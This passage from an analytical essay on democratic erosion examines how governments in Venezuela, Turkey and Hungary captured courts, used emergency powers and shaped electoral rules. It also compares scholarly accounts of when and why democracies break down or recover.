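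These events fit two of the readings set out at the start. The government captured the court during the erosion stage, and the court later disabled the legislature, which is the kind of evidence that distinguishes preparation from coincidence. But the government went that far only after losing an election, as one would expect if erosion normally makes a final step unnecessary. An economic crisis helps explain why the government lost voters, but not how the Assembly lost its powers. Judges whom the ruling party had put in place removed those powers in a series of documented judgments. Someone still had to enforce the judgments, and the military had its own stake in the regime.

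### Rulings 155 and 156

On 21 March 2017 the Assembly called for the Organization of American States (OAS) to apply its democratic charter to Venezuela. A week later the Constitutional Chamber responded with Ruling 155, which annulled the Assembly's resolution and held that deputies had no immunity while the Assembly remained in contempt. The ruling also ordered Maduro to take whatever civil, military, criminal or other measures he thought necessary to keep the country governable, and to revise laws, including the code of military justice.

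Ruling 156, on 29 March, answered a question from the state oil company, which by law needed the Assembly's approval for joint ventures with private firms. The judges lifted that requirement, but they also ruled that as long as the contempt lasted, the Chamber would exercise the Assembly's legislative powers itself or pass them to a body of its choice.

Most governments in the Americas condemned the rulings. On 31 March the attorney general, Luisa Ortega, who had been loyal to the government until then, said publicly that they violated the constitutional order. Maduro said he had known nothing about them and called a meeting of the national defense council, which had no authority over the court. On 1 April the Chamber issued two "clarifications", Rulings 157 and 158, which withdrew the claim to legislative power, the limits on legislators' immunity and the passage on military justice.

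Ruling 156 changed little in practice, since the Assembly had been unable to pass a valid law for months, but the court was now openly taking over another branch. Couso (2017), in *Venezuela's Recent Constitutional Crisis*, argues that a controlled court is useful to an autocrat only while it keeps some appearance of impartiality, and that the judges had lost this by acting so openly. He also thinks that foreign pressure gave uneasy insiders room to object.

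The argument about appearances explains only part of the reaction. Casal Hernández thinks the Chamber had lost its legitimacy long before and relied on coercion to enforce its judgments, so few Venezuelans can have changed their minds about its impartiality that week. A better explanation may be that the earlier rulings had dealt with small technical matters of session rules, oaths and budget procedure, while Ruling 156 put their combined effect in one sentence. This gave people who disliked the trend a single event to oppose at the same time. Ortega's position also mattered, because the government could not dismiss her as an opposition politician.

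The government also lost little by backing down, because the clarifications left the contempt doctrine in place and the Assembly as powerless in April as it had been in early March. Large protests followed anyway, and more than 90 people died violently at demonstrations between 4 April and 20 June.

### The Constituent Assembly

Within two months Maduro had found another way to replace the legislature, decreeing an election in May for a new constituent assembly. Chávez had asked voters in 1999 whether they wanted one, but Maduro did not, and the Constitutional Chamber ruled on 31 May and 12 June that he did not need to. The voting rules heavily favored the government. They combined skewed territorial districts with separate seats for particular social groups, so some citizens had more votes than others.

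The new body, which took office after the July election, claimed unlimited power, including the power to change the constitution without a referendum. It passed laws in place of the National Assembly and worked with the Supreme Tribunal to lift the immunity of opposition deputies. This went further than Ruling 156. But the body had been elected, though in a distorted vote, and it had a precedent from 1999, when judges accepted that a constituent assembly stood above the existing institutions. Maduro could present its actions as the will of the people more easily than he could a ruling by seven judges.

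Ortega and the foreign governments had therefore forced the court to retract the wording of one act, but they had not restored the Assembly's powers. Their resistance did little to stop the government, which still controlled the court and could use other means against the Assembly.

### When did democracy end?

Scholars and journalists give dates up to seventeen years apart for the end of Venezuelan democracy, partly because they mean different things by democracy. If democracy requires an independent high court, Venezuela stopped being one very early. Casal Hernández dates the first capture of the court to 1999 and 2000. In his account, the judges had been laying the legal groundwork from their first decisions, so he rejects the view of the legal scholars David Landau and Rosalind Dixon that the Chamber's abuses were of a weaker kind until December 2015. Yet he calls the overall regime a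 hybrid for most of this time, and openly authoritarian only from 2016 or 2017. Garcia Holgado and Sánchez Urribarri also call it a hybrid, close to full autocracy, by the time Maduro took over in 2013.

Caracas Chronicles' *When Did Venezuelan Democracy Die?* dates the end of Venezuelan democracy to December 2015. In its account, the country could still have returned gradually to democracy if the new Assembly had been free to appoint judges and an electoral council, but the government decided to prevent that.

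The December 2015 election is the best evidence against dating the dictatorship earlier. The contest was heavily skewed in the government's favor, but the government lost and the electoral council announced the result. An earlier date implies that a government can lose a national election and still be a dictatorship, which is possible but stretches the term. Over the following months, winning an election stopped giving the winner power.

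It is harder to name one final step in Venezuela, because the seizure of power was completed through a series of legal acts. Ruling 156 was the most dramatic, but the judges withdrew most of it within three days. The ruling of 2 September 2016 fits the definition better, because it left the elected legislature unable to pass any valid act, and the government kept it in force. Although it was more important than Ruling 156, it drew much less resistance. The blocking of a recall referendum against Maduro closed the other constitutional route to removing him, and the Constituent Assembly then made the arrangement hard to reverse.

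### Does court packing always go with democratic decay?

Garcia Holgado and Sánchez Urribarri compared Venezuela with Argentina to test whether a government that packs a court is always on its way to autocracy. In April 1990, Argentina's President Carlos Menem enlarged the Supreme Court from five judges to nine. Two judges also resigned, so he appointed six, all of whom had personal or party ties to him. The new court was very helpful to his government. When a trial judge stopped the sale of the state airline, the Supreme Court overruled the judge within hours. It also upheld a decree that turned most bank deposits into ten-year government bonds.

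But Argentina's democracy scores stayed level throughout Menem's presidency. In 1993 he wanted to amend the constitution so that he could run again, and the constitution did not make clear whether this required two thirds of all members of Congress or only of those present. A favorable court ruling would have let him bypass the opposition, but he never asked for one and negotiated with the main opposition party instead. When his supporters later sought a third consecutive term, which the amended constitution plainly ruled out, the court refused. According to a witness the two scholars interviewed, the chief justice, an old friend of Menem's, offered to resign rather than go along.

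The paper concludes that the important difference between the two cases of court packing is their purpose. Menem wanted judges who would approve his economic program, while Chávez wanted judges who would help him replace the political system. It groups Franklin Roosevelt's failed 1937 plan to enlarge the US Supreme Court with Menem's.

One counterexample can refute a claim about what "always" happens, but it cannot show that purpose decides the outcome. Purpose is also difficult to establish in advance. The two scholars rightly insist on evidence from before the packing, so that nobody infers the motive from the result, but they concede that clear criteria do not yet exist. Even in their main case, the motive is open to dispute. They say that Chávez aimed at a new regime from the start, whereas Casal Hernández thinks it more likely that several trends came together in the court's first years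 than that anyone followed a comprehensive plan. The appointments of 2015 also fit their definition badly. They define court packing as adding judges to create a new majority, but the government already had a majority on the court and was protecting it against an election result.

Menem also faced limits that Chávez did not. The opposition had enough seats in Congress to make him bargain over the constitution, and his bid for a third term failed because a few of the judges he had appointed would not ignore the constitution's explicit text. If the court had been slightly more compliant, Argentina might look like a different kind of case. In Venezuela, the coalition that packed the court in 2004 also controlled the legislature and had a friendly electoral council. Outsiders can see which other veto players remain much more easily than they can judge a president's intentions.

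Casal Hernández offers another early sign, one that can be recognized without knowing the judges' motives. From its first judgments in 2000, the Constitutional Chamber kept enlarging its powers, for example by claiming the right to issue binding interpretations of the constitution without a concrete case. It rarely used those powers to protect a right or limit the government. Constitutional courts in healthy democracies also expand their jurisdiction, but usually to decide something for a claimant.

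US forces seized Maduro in January 2026. Xinhua's *Venezuela's acting president says "revamped" electoral body to organize future elections* (2026) reports that the acting president, Delcy Rodríguez, has promised elections under a "revamped" electoral authority. In early December, The Rio Times' *Venezuela's Acting President Urges Calm* (2026) reported that she had still set no date. The National Assembly is choosing an entirely new Supreme Tribunal, and 16 of the 20 current judges have applied to stay, as Montero reports in *80% de los jueces del Supremo venezolano, afines al chavismo, se postulan*.

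## Turkey, 2010 to 2018: a state of emergency after a failed coup

Turkey's government gained most of its power after surviving an attempted coup. On the night of 15 July 2016, a group of officers bombed the parliament, seized a television station and tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, whose Justice and Development Party (AKP) had governed since 2002. They failed within hours. Five days later the government declared a state of emergency, which lasted two years. While it was in force, voters narrowly approved a new system that concentrated executive power in the presidency.

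### The courts and the press before 2016

The AKP grew out of political Islam, and the generals, senior judges and the main secular party, the Republican People's Party (CHP), distrusted it from the start. In 2007 it won a second election with 47 percent of the vote and soon moved to lift the headscarf ban in universities. The chief public prosecutor responded by asking the Constitutional Court to close the party and ban its leaders from politics. In 2008 the court found that the AKP had violated secularism, but the vote to ban the party narrowly failed, and the court cut its public funding instead.

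Two years later, amid rumors of another case, the AKP proposed enlarging the Constitutional Court and the judicial council, which appoints and disciplines judges. It lacked the votes to amend the constitution through parliament alone, so it held a referendum in September 2010 and won easily. Many liberals and European Union officials supported the change because they thought the judges had overstepped. In *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?*, Cleary and Öztürk report that many Turkish scholars now see the referendum as a turning point because Erdoğan later used his influence over the courts to prosecute opponents.

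At first he shared that influence with the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States. They had supported the AKP for a decade and held many posts in the judiciary and the armed forces. The alliance was already weakening when prosecutors opened corruption inquiries into members of the government in December 2013. Erdoğan's government called the inquiries a first coup attempt by the Gülenists. It transferred or investigated many suspected sympathizers in public service and began closing Gülenist institutions, including the newspaper *Zaman*. In early 2014 parliament gave the justice minister more control over the judicial council. The Constitutional Court struck down parts of that law, but by then the minister had replaced many of the council's staff. That autumn, judges voted to fill some of the council's seats, and candidates friendly to the government won most of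 them.

### How the emergency worked

Article 120 of the constitution allowed the government to declare an emergency in response to widespread violence aimed at destroying the democratic order. Once parliament approved it, the government could issue emergency decrees. The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe, accepted that the government had good reasons to declare the emergency but found that its measures went beyond what the constitution allowed (Council of Europe, *Turkey had good reasons to declare the state of emergency*, 2016).

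The constitution limited these powers in several ways, but the Venice Commission's *Opinion on Emergency Decree Laws Nos. 667-676* (2016) describes how little those limits restrained the government in the first months.

| Limit on paper | What happened in 2016 |
|---|---|
| The government submits each decree to parliament the same day | Parliament reviewed no decrees for over two months, then missed its 30-day deadline for some |
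| Decrees comply with the 1983 law on emergencies | The government issued decrees that plainly departed from it |
| Restrictions on rights last only as long as the emergency | The government dismissed people and closed institutions permanently |

The first decree took effect on 23 July, and by early December the government had issued at least twelve. In less than five months it removed more than 100,000 civil servants, officers, judges, teachers and academics from their jobs. The purge also helped guard against another coup. The authorities arrested and prosecuted tens of thousands of people. Police could hold suspects for 30 days and deny them access to a lawyer for the first five. The decrees also closed schools, charities, unions and media outlets that the government linked to Gülen, and the state took their property without compensation.

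The government had to ask parliament to renew the emergency every few months. By March 2017 parliament had extended it twice, the second time after a terrorist attack on New Year's Eve, according to the Venice Commission (2017). The renewals continued until July 2018.

### Why no court reviewed the decrees

Article 148 of the constitution barred challenges to emergency decrees before the Constitutional Court. In 1991, however, the court ruled that it could examine whether a decree reached beyond the period or region of the emergency, because a decree that did so was not protected by Article 148. The CHP relied on this argument in September 2016, when it challenged the first decree for introducing permanent measures. On 13 October the court abandoned its earlier case law, read the article literally and refused to examine the decree.

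Two months earlier the court had used the same decree to dismiss two of its own members. The other high courts and the judicial council had used it to dismiss thousands of judges. The Venice Commission observed that a judge challenging the purge's legality would have to persuade courts that had already taken part in it.

The Constitutional Court could review a decree only after parliament approved it, which made it an ordinary law. Parliament's delay, under a government majority, therefore also prevented review by the court. Some decrees came with lists of people to dismiss, and the government argued that these lists were legislation, so nobody on them could appeal to any court. People dismissed by a ministry under the same decree could appeal. By early November the Constitutional Court had received more than 45,000 individual complaints.

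### The referendum of April 2017

Erdoğan had wanted an executive presidency for years. The amendments he put to the voters on 16 April 2017 abolished the office of prime minister and let the president appoint ministers without a vote of confidence and issue decrees on executive matters at any time. Hundreds of journalists were in custody at the time of the vote, along with opposition politicians including Selahattin Demirtaş, the leader of the main Kurdish party. The amendments passed by about three percentage points.

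The referendum made only some of the emergency powers permanent. The new ordinary decrees are weaker than the emergency ones, since they cannot regulate basic rights and any act of parliament overrides them. But the president can now declare an emergency and issue emergency decrees alone, whereas the old constitution required him to act with the cabinet. Parliament still has to approve both the declaration and the decrees.

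Other emergency powers survived in ordinary law. Days after the emergency ended in July 2018, parliament allowed the authorities to keep dismissing public servants for suspected terrorist links, initially for three years, and gave provincial governors new powers to restrict movement. Decree 674 of September 2016 had let the government appoint replacements for elected mayors whom it suspended on terrorism charges. Parliament made this power permanent, and the government used it again after later local elections, mainly against Kurdish mayors. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Replacement of Elected Candidates and Mayors* repeats objections that the commission first raised during the emergency.

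### Did erosion or the coup make this possible?

Erdoğan's plan for a presidential system had stalled before July 2016. The AKP lost its majority in June 2015 and regained it that November only after renewed fighting with Kurdish militants had stirred nationalist feeling. Even AKP voters and politicians showed little enthusiasm for the plan, and the party was slightly short of the three fifths of parliament needed to call a referendum on it.

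After the failed coup, which Erdoğan called "a gift from God", his approval rose to 68 percent. Opposition parties that had fought his plans joined the AKP in celebrating the coup's defeat, and a nationalist party later gave the AKP the votes it lacked in parliament. The violence also met the legal condition for an emergency, which court packing could not have done. Even with these advantages, and with prominent opponents in jail, the government barely won the referendum, and it would probably have lost without the coup.

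The earlier erosion mattered more for how far the government could go. The clearest evidence comes from the judicial council, which the government had brought under its influence in 2014. The council suspended more than 2,000 judges the day after the coup attempt, before any decree existed, so it must have had names ready. A more independent council might have demanded evidence in each case, which would have made the purge of the courts much slower.

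The Constitutional Court is a less clear example of how capturing a court prepares the way for a final step. The AKP enlarged it in 2010, and it later declined to review the emergency decrees. But it had struck down parts of the government's judicial law in 2014 and ruled in favor of two jailed journalists in early 2016. It became much more cautious after the failed coup, when thousands of judges were losing their jobs and two of its own members had already lost theirs. The literal text of Article 148 also supported its decision. Fear, or a sincere reading of the constitution, explains the refusal at least as well as the 2010 changes do.

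In the simple calculation from the first section, erosion had raised Erdoğan's chance of success somewhat, and the coup attempt raised it much more within a few hours. The coup attempt may also have left him with less to lose from a failed bid for more power, because after the 2013 inquiries and an armed attempt to remove him, he could expect prison or worse if he lost power in any way.

### Does a radical opposition help the ruler?

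The coup is central to Cleary and Öztürk's explanation of why erosion only sometimes ends in dictatorship. They argue that scholars have focused too much on rulers and too little on their opponents. They call opposition moderate if it tries to block particular measures or win the next election, and radical if it tries to remove the ruler by other means before the term ends. A lawful tactic can still be radical, as the 2008 case against the AKP was, because it aimed to ban the governing party.

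Opponents usually start with moderate tactics, since they are unsure what the ruler intends and hope to win the next election. A second defeat makes waiting less attractive, especially if the ruler has grown stronger. But a radical attempt to remove the ruler damages democracy even if it succeeds, because it removes an elected leader by force. If it fails, the opposition loses public support and the ruler gains a pretext to go further. Cleary and Öztürk compare five countries in which the ruler won a second election convincingly.

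| Country and period | Opposition after the second election | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, 1999–2009 | radical from 2002 | ruler takes full control |
| Turkey, 2002–2017 | radical in 2008–2010 and 2015–2016 | ruler takes full control |
| Thailand, 2001–2006 | radical in 2006 | army removes the ruler |
| Bolivia, 2006–2019 | moderate until 2019 | ruler resigns after the army suggests it |
| Ecuador, 2007–2017 | moderate | democracy survives |

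In Thailand, opponents of Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra boycotted an election to cause a constitutional crisis, and some of them appealed to the army, which took power that September. In Ecuador, by contrast, opposition leaders took care to direct their protests at Correa's policies. When a crowd in Guayaquil chanted for him to go, the city's mayor, Jaime Nebot, replied that they would have to remove him at the ballot box. Correa's chosen successor won the 2017 election and reversed some of Correa's worst measures.

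Turkey strongly supports half of this argument. The 2008 case helped the AKP assemble a broad coalition for its judicial reform, and without the failed coup Erdoğan could not have declared a state of emergency. Cleary and Öztürk concede that the AKP might have targeted the judiciary anyway, but doubt that it would have won so much support.

The case gives much less support to the claim that moderation protects democracy. The parties that ran against Erdoğan in elections behaved moderately in July 2016. They fought the coup and then publicly supported the government, partly to keep Erdoğan from exploiting the crisis, but he still jailed some of their politicians. The radicals were former allies of the government inside the army, and no opposition party controlled them. A CHP leader who knew the study's findings could have done little differently that summer.

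Radical opposition may also be partly a result of advanced erosion. The Gülenist officers acted when the government was about to purge them, and Cleary and Öztürk themselves predict that opponents turn radical as a ruler takes more power. They argue that their cases were similar enough to compare and that opponents in each had real choices, but with only five countries it is difficult to tell cause from effect. Ecuador's opposition also benefited from an economic downturn and from Correa's successor, who unexpectedly broke with him.

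Venezuela after 2009, which their account does not cover, is a harder test of moderate tactics. These tactics helped the opposition win the legislature in 2015, but the supreme court, which Chávez had packed partly in response to earlier attempts to remove him, made that victory ineffective. Moderation therefore seems to work best while the courts and election authorities can still ensure that election winners gain power.

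### İmamoğlu and the elections that remain

The 2017 amendments left competitive elections in place, and voters could still lawfully remove Erdoğan, so Turkey never quite reached a final step as defined here. The opposition showed that this threat was real in 2019, when Ekrem İmamoğlu of the CHP narrowly won Istanbul's mayoral election. The election board annulled the result, and he won the rerun by a much larger margin. He won again in 2024, and the CHP prepared to nominate him for president.

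In March 2025 İmamoğlu's university annulled his degree, which a presidential candidate needs, and police detained him the next day. He has been in jail since, on charges of corruption, bribery and rigging tenders. Prosecutors want 828 to 2,352 years in prison, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *İmamoğlu begins 4-day defense in corruption trial*. He denies the charges and calls them political. The trial opened in March 2026 with 107 defendants in custody. By 4 December the case had 436 defendants, and the court kept 37 of them in custody. Hearings resume on 4 January 2027 (Yeni Akit's *‘İmamoğlu suç örgütü’ davası 4 Ocak’a ertelendi* (2026)).

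Courts have also banned him from politics in two smaller cases. In September a judge convicted him of insulting another mayor. He had been acquitted twice, but an appeals court overturned both acquittals on procedural grounds. If the ban survives an appeal, the city council will choose a new mayor, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *İmamoğlu handed jail term, political ban in insult case*. On 18 November another court convicted him and eight others of rigging the CHP's 2023 leadership election, which they deny. It acquitted İzmir's mayor, who had since joined the AKP, and two other defendants, according to Bianet's *CHP 38. Kurultay Davası* (2026). The verdicts look selective, though one defector's acquittal is weak evidence by itself.

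In May 2026 a court also changed the opposition's leadership by annulling the same party election and reinstating Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, who had lost the 2023 presidential election to Erdoğan, as CHP chairman. The ousted leader, Özgür Özel, then founded the New Party and took 90 MPs with him, which made it the largest opposition party in parliament, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Court hands prison term, political ban on İmamoğlu over CHP 2023 congress*. İmamoğlu has joined the party from prison.

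## Hungary, 2010 to 2026: sixteen years of erosion ended by an election

Hungary is the hardest test for the two-stage account. For sixteen years Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, weakened almost every domestic check on its power, and for most of the last six years it could also govern by decree. Yet it never attempted a sudden seizure of power. In April 2026 it lost an election under rules it had written, and Orbán conceded.

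### The two-thirds majority

In 2010 Fidesz won about 53 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats. Hungary's parliament has a single chamber and can amend the constitution by a two-thirds vote, so Fidesz could amend it alone, without the referendum Erdoğan needed in Turkey. In 2011 it replaced the constitution with a new one, the Fundamental Law.

The Constitutional Court was the strongest check left. Fidesz took away the real say that opposition parties had in choosing the court's judges, as Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek explain in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* (2026). Fidesz also enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. After the judges struck down a retroactive 98 percent tax, Fidesz barred them from reviewing most laws on taxes and public finances.

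The court resisted for a while, as the legal scholar Tímea Drinóczi describes in Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Politics in Action* (2026). Parliament had passed a set of "transitional provisions" separately and declared them part of the constitution, which would have put them beyond the court's reach. In December 2012 the judges rejected that label and annulled some of the provisions. Three months later Fidesz wrote many of the disputed rules into the constitution itself. It also limited the court's review of constitutional amendments to whether parliament had followed the correct procedure, and the judges accepted this limit in May 2013.

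By 2016 the court was helping the government. Fidesz had lost its two-thirds majority in by-elections, so it failed to pass an amendment on Hungary's "constitutional identity", a concept it wanted to use against European Union law. Soon afterward the judges developed the concept themselves in a ruling. As in Venezuela, a friendly court was especially useful when the government lacked the votes in the legislature.

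The government also lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which forced out many senior judges in 2012. That November, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the change was unlawful age discrimination. By then successors held many of the posts, and many of the senior judges never got their former positions back.

Fidesz also prepared for the possibility of losing office. According to Gizińska (2026), in *Amending Hungary’s Constitution to dismantle Fidesz’s grip on power*, it did so mainly by giving the heads of courts and oversight bodies long terms and by putting about 35 subjects, including family policy and taxation, under laws that only a two-thirds majority could change. A Budget Council could also veto the budget, and the president could dissolve parliament if it had not adopted one by the end of March. A later government with an ordinary majority could therefore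 have changed very little, and Fidesz's appointees could have forced it into a new election.

### Elections and the press

Fidesz replaced the electoral law in 2011. Of the 199 seats, 106 now go to the candidates with the most votes in their districts, and the parties share the other 93 according to their list votes. A party that wins a district also receives extra list votes for its margin over the runner-up, which is called winner compensation. *How Viktor Orbán Loses* (Scheppele, 2026) puts some rural districts at 30,000 voters and some urban ones at 90,000, so a vote in the countryside, where Fidesz was strongest, could count three times as much as one in a city.

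*How Viktor Orban Got Rolled by His Own Gerrymander* (Washington Monthly, 2026) gives the election results up to 2018. *Magyar’s Constitutional Moment* (Sadurski, 2026) gives those for 2022, and *Hungary election 2026* (Daily News Hungary, 2026) gives the final count for 2026.

| Election | Winner | Share of votes | Share of districts | Share of all seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 53% | 98% | 68% |
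| 2014 | Fidesz | under 45% | 91% | 67% |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49% | 86% | 67% |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | over 80% | 68% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53% | 91% | 71% |

Fidesz won two thirds of the seats in 2010 under the older election rules, so its own election law cannot explain that result. The law's effect is clearer in 2014, when Fidesz's vote share fell by about eight percentage points but it still kept two thirds of the seats. A divided opposition also helped Fidesz, since a district candidate can win with well under half the vote if several opponents split the rest.

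The government controlled public broadcasting, and businessmen allied with it took over much of the private media. Regulators refused to renew the license of Klubrádió, a radio station critical of the government, which lost its frequency in 2021. The EU's Court of Justice did not rule until February 2026 that the refusal had violated freedom of expression, according to Wahl's legal timeline *Hungary* (2026). In 2022 parliament also stripped parties without seats of their votes on the National Election Commission, according to ODIHR's *Hungary, Parliamentary Elections, 12 April 2026* (2026). That rule mostly affects new parties.

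### Six years of decrees

In March 2020 the government declared a "state of danger" over the coronavirus, a type of emergency under the Fundamental Law that lets the cabinet issue emergency decrees. On 30 March parliament passed an act that let the government keep these decrees in force with no end date, though parliament could withdraw the authorization. Parliament repealed the act in June but replaced it with a law that let the government declare a health emergency and take many measures by decree. The state of danger returned that autumn. In May 2022, a few days before the state of danger was due to expire, the government declared a new one over the war in Ukraine. Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026) points out that Orbán's last government spent essentially its whole four-year term under emergency rule.

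The war-related state of danger alone produced more than 170 decrees, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary 6 year state of emergency ends* (2026). Many concerned everyday economic policy, such as fuel prices, retail profit margins and loan payments for farmers. Others had little to do with the war. On 3 February 2026 the government ordered the courts to end all pending cases about a "solidarity contribution" that local governments had to pay to the state, including one from Budapest, which the opposition governed. *Same Old, Same Old* (2026), a brief by the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, argues that this was typical of how the government used its emergency powers. A constitutional amendment had required parliament to authorize decrees that overrode its acts, but the group considers this safeguard illusory because the government had a stable two-thirds majority.

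That majority also makes the decrees hard to interpret as a step toward seizing power. German chancellors used decrees after 1930 because they had no majority in the Reichstag, while Fidesz could have passed almost any of its decrees as a law. Decrees were faster and let it avoid public debate. They still did damage, because people got used to a parliament that seldom debated important decisions beforehand, and a decree could suddenly take away a local government's chance to be heard in court.

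The emergency ended a month after the 2026 election. Péter Magyar, who had defeated Orbán, asked the outgoing government to extend it until 31 May, because at least 160 decrees would otherwise lapse. The government declined, and on 9 May the new parliament voted instead to turn emergency decrees into ordinary law. The state of danger ended on 13 May, and the new act took effect the next day (DLA Piper's *Hungary* (2026)). Some of Orbán's emergency measures, including the subsidized fuel price, therefore stayed in force.

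### How the electoral rules turned against Fidesz

Magyar had belonged to Fidesz for about twenty years and knew how it won elections. His new center-right party, Tisza, won 53.2 percent of the list vote on 12 April 2026, to Fidesz's 38.6 percent. Turnout was almost 80 percent, the highest since the end of communism. Tisza took 141 of the 199 seats, including 96 of the 106 districts.

If the parties that entered parliament had shared all the seats in proportion to their list votes, Tisza would have won about 109, enough to govern but 24 short of a constitutional majority. Its extra seats came mainly from the districts. According to Daily News Hungary, the research institute Political Capital calculated that Tisza would have reached two thirds even without winner compensation.

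Rural districts had fewer voters, which had helped Fidesz only because it dominated the countryside. Earlier opposition leaders had rarely campaigned outside the big cities, but Magyar spent most of two years in rural areas, sometimes holding six or eight rallies a day. Once he led in the villages too, he needed fewer votes to win a seat there than in Budapest. A party that wins many districts by modest margins can also lose most of them at once when opinion shifts by a few points.

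The contest was still unfair. International observers found that the ruling party had benefited from the removal of spending limits, more public money for parliamentary groups and government advertising that amplified its campaign (OSCE PA's *Hungary’s parliamentary elections* (2026)). By V-Dem's measure, Hungary had stopped being a democracy in 2018. But voters could still remove the government lawfully, so Hungary had not gone through a final step as defined here.

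### Why Fidesz lost

One explanation for Orbán's defeat is that he made serious mistakes. *Democracy in Trouble*, by Williamson, Akor and Edgell, pairs five democracies that survived attacks by their own leaders with similar ones that broke down. It matches Hungary with South Korea, which had almost the same democracy score when President Lee Myung-bak began restricting the media in 2008, but recovered. In the countries that recovered, economic mismanagement and corruption set off protests. Leaders then overestimated their popularity, underestimated the institutions that could check them, and lost office through an election or impeachment. Where democracy broke down, leaders escaped blame by giving voters a common enemy, for example through xenophobia or culture wars.

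Orbán fits the second description up to 2022 and the first afterward. Végh (2026), in *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy*, argues that economic stagnation, government failures and visible corruption had worn down support for Fidesz, and that more fearmongering did not win it back. So the kind of mistake that saved other democracies can also lead to a leader's defeat years after democracy has broken down. However, it is easy to call a decision a mistake once the leader has lost. Williamson and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because they draw them from nine cases.

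Under Hungary's rules, the opposition probably had to unite to win, and in 2026 smaller parties stood aside to avoid splitting the vote. But unity was not enough, because the opposition had also run as a coalition in 2022 and won only 37 percent. Unlike that coalition, Magyar attracted former Fidesz voters. Hungary fits Cleary and Öztürk's argument about moderate opposition better than Turkey does, because the main Hungarian opposition parties tried to remove Orbán through elections and never gave him a failed coup to exploit.

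The EU was slow to defend Hungary's institutions, but it helped by freezing billions of euros in funds over corruption and attacks on judicial independence. Wahl reports that about €10.4 billion was blocked in May 2026, while *Hungary's Constitutional Boomerang* (Spuller, 2026) gives a figure of at least €18 billion. The freeze made a weak economy worse and gave Magyar something concrete to promise.

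The EU also protected Magyar himself. Orbán's chief prosecutor wanted to charge him with a minor crime for throwing someone's phone into the Danube after an argument in a bar, but Magyar was a member of the European Parliament, which refused to lift his immunity. İmamoğlu, Erdoğan's strongest rival, had no comparable protection from outside Turkey and has been in jail since 2025.

### Why Fidesz accepted defeat

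These explanations account for the defeat better than for the peaceful handover. Most commentators had expected Fidesz to resist, according to Talking Points Memo's *Three Lessons From Hungary on How to Beat Competitive Authoritarianism*. Fidesz had the means to try, because the new parliament did not meet until 9 May. For almost four weeks, the party kept its two-thirds majority, its decree powers and a Constitutional Court full of its own appointees. Venezuela's ruling party had used a similar period in December 2015 to fill the supreme court.

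Last-minute appointments would have been much less useful in Hungary than in Venezuela, because Tisza was about to get its own two-thirds majority and could have undone them within weeks. Maduro also remained president after his party lost the legislature, so he kept control of the police and army. Orbán lost the legislature and the executive together, because Hungary's parliament chooses the prime minister.

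The only other ways to stay in power were to prevent the new parliament from meeting or to annul the election. Tisza had won by more than 900,000 votes, which left no plausible legal pretext for either. Végh argues that open repression or large-scale fraud would have been very costly in an economy that depends on foreign investment. The EU could also have cut off more money.

It is unclear whether the security forces would have helped Orbán seize power openly. Members of the police and the military had given independent journalists evidence of abuses of power during the campaign, which suggests that he could not rely on all of them. But the state security services had infiltrated Magyar's campaign, so some officials were willing to work for the party. Fidesz never gave the security forces an order that would have tested their loyalty, so it is hard to tell whether Orbán lacked the support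 for an open seizure or did not want one.

By the calculation in the first section, a final step would have added little to Orbán's power before April 2026, because he could already win every important vote in parliament. The long terms and two-thirds laws made a final step even less valuable, because they seemed likely to protect much of what Fidesz had built if it lost. They failed only because Tisza also won a two-thirds majority. By the time a final step would have made a real difference to Orbán, it was unlikely to succeed.

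Hungary is therefore good evidence that gradual erosion can take the place of a sudden seizure of power. It also shows that a ruler who loses an election does not always attempt such a seizure, even after capturing the courts. Had Tisza won only 109 seats, Fidesz's appointees could have obstructed the new government for years, and Fidesz would have had more reason to use them against it.

### Restoration by the same method

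Magyar's government began dismantling these arrangements soon after it took office on 9 May. In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, including time already served, which rules out Orbán's return. On 13 July it adopted a much larger package, the 17th amendment, which did the following:

- ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had elected in 2024
- restored an age limit of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which removed four of the 15, including the court's president, Péter Polt
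- reduced the number of subjects that require a two-thirds law, and abolished the Budget Council's veto
- barred anyone who has served 12 years in parliament from running again

The government had said it would start proceedings to remove Sulyok if he refused to sign. He signed on 18 July, saying that the amendment respected the letter of the law but inflicted "a deep wound" on constitutional values (The Straits Times' *Hungary’s Orban-allied president signs law change ending his term in office* (2026)).

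Opponents asked the Constitutional Court to overturn the changes. In August the court refused, citing the 2013 limit that Fidesz had introduced to protect its own amendments. Polt dissented and urged the court to interpret its powers more broadly, as it had in 2012 when it resisted Fidesz.

The main objection to the amendment is that Tisza changed the constitution quickly to target particular people, as critics had blamed Fidesz for doing. Gizińska warns that any later government with two thirds of the seats could cite the precedent to dismiss officials it disliked. The new president, András Baka, took office after a constitutional amendment ended his predecessor's term early. Fidesz's new constitution had ended Baka's own term as president of the Supreme Court three and a half years early, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that this had violated his rights.

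Defenders of removal reply that fixed terms exist to protect independent officials. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *The removal of high public office holders* (2026) argues that officials who served the old majority instead of checking it should be removable, because they helped erode the rule of law and could obstruct its restoration. The usual cautionary example is Poland, where entrenched office-holders have held back a similar effort (IACL-AIDC Blog, *Constitutional Reconstruction and Removal of Veto Players*, 2026).

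Fazekas and colleagues of the Helsinki Committee take a middle position. They think President Sulyok's removal could be justified, but only with clear reasons and broad consultation. The government gave the public five days to comment and removed him in a single sentence, with hardly any explanation. They also consider age the wrong criterion for removing the judges. They would have removed every judge Fidesz chose without meaningful opposition involvement, and given today's opposition a role in choosing the successors.

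Whether the amendment repeats Fidesz's method depends partly on whose power it limits. Several provisions go against what Fidesz did by limiting Tisza's own power. The Constitutional Court can again review tax and budget laws and elect its own president, and judges now propose the candidates for the top judicial posts. With fewer laws requiring a two-thirds majority, a later government will also find it easier to reverse Tisza's policies.

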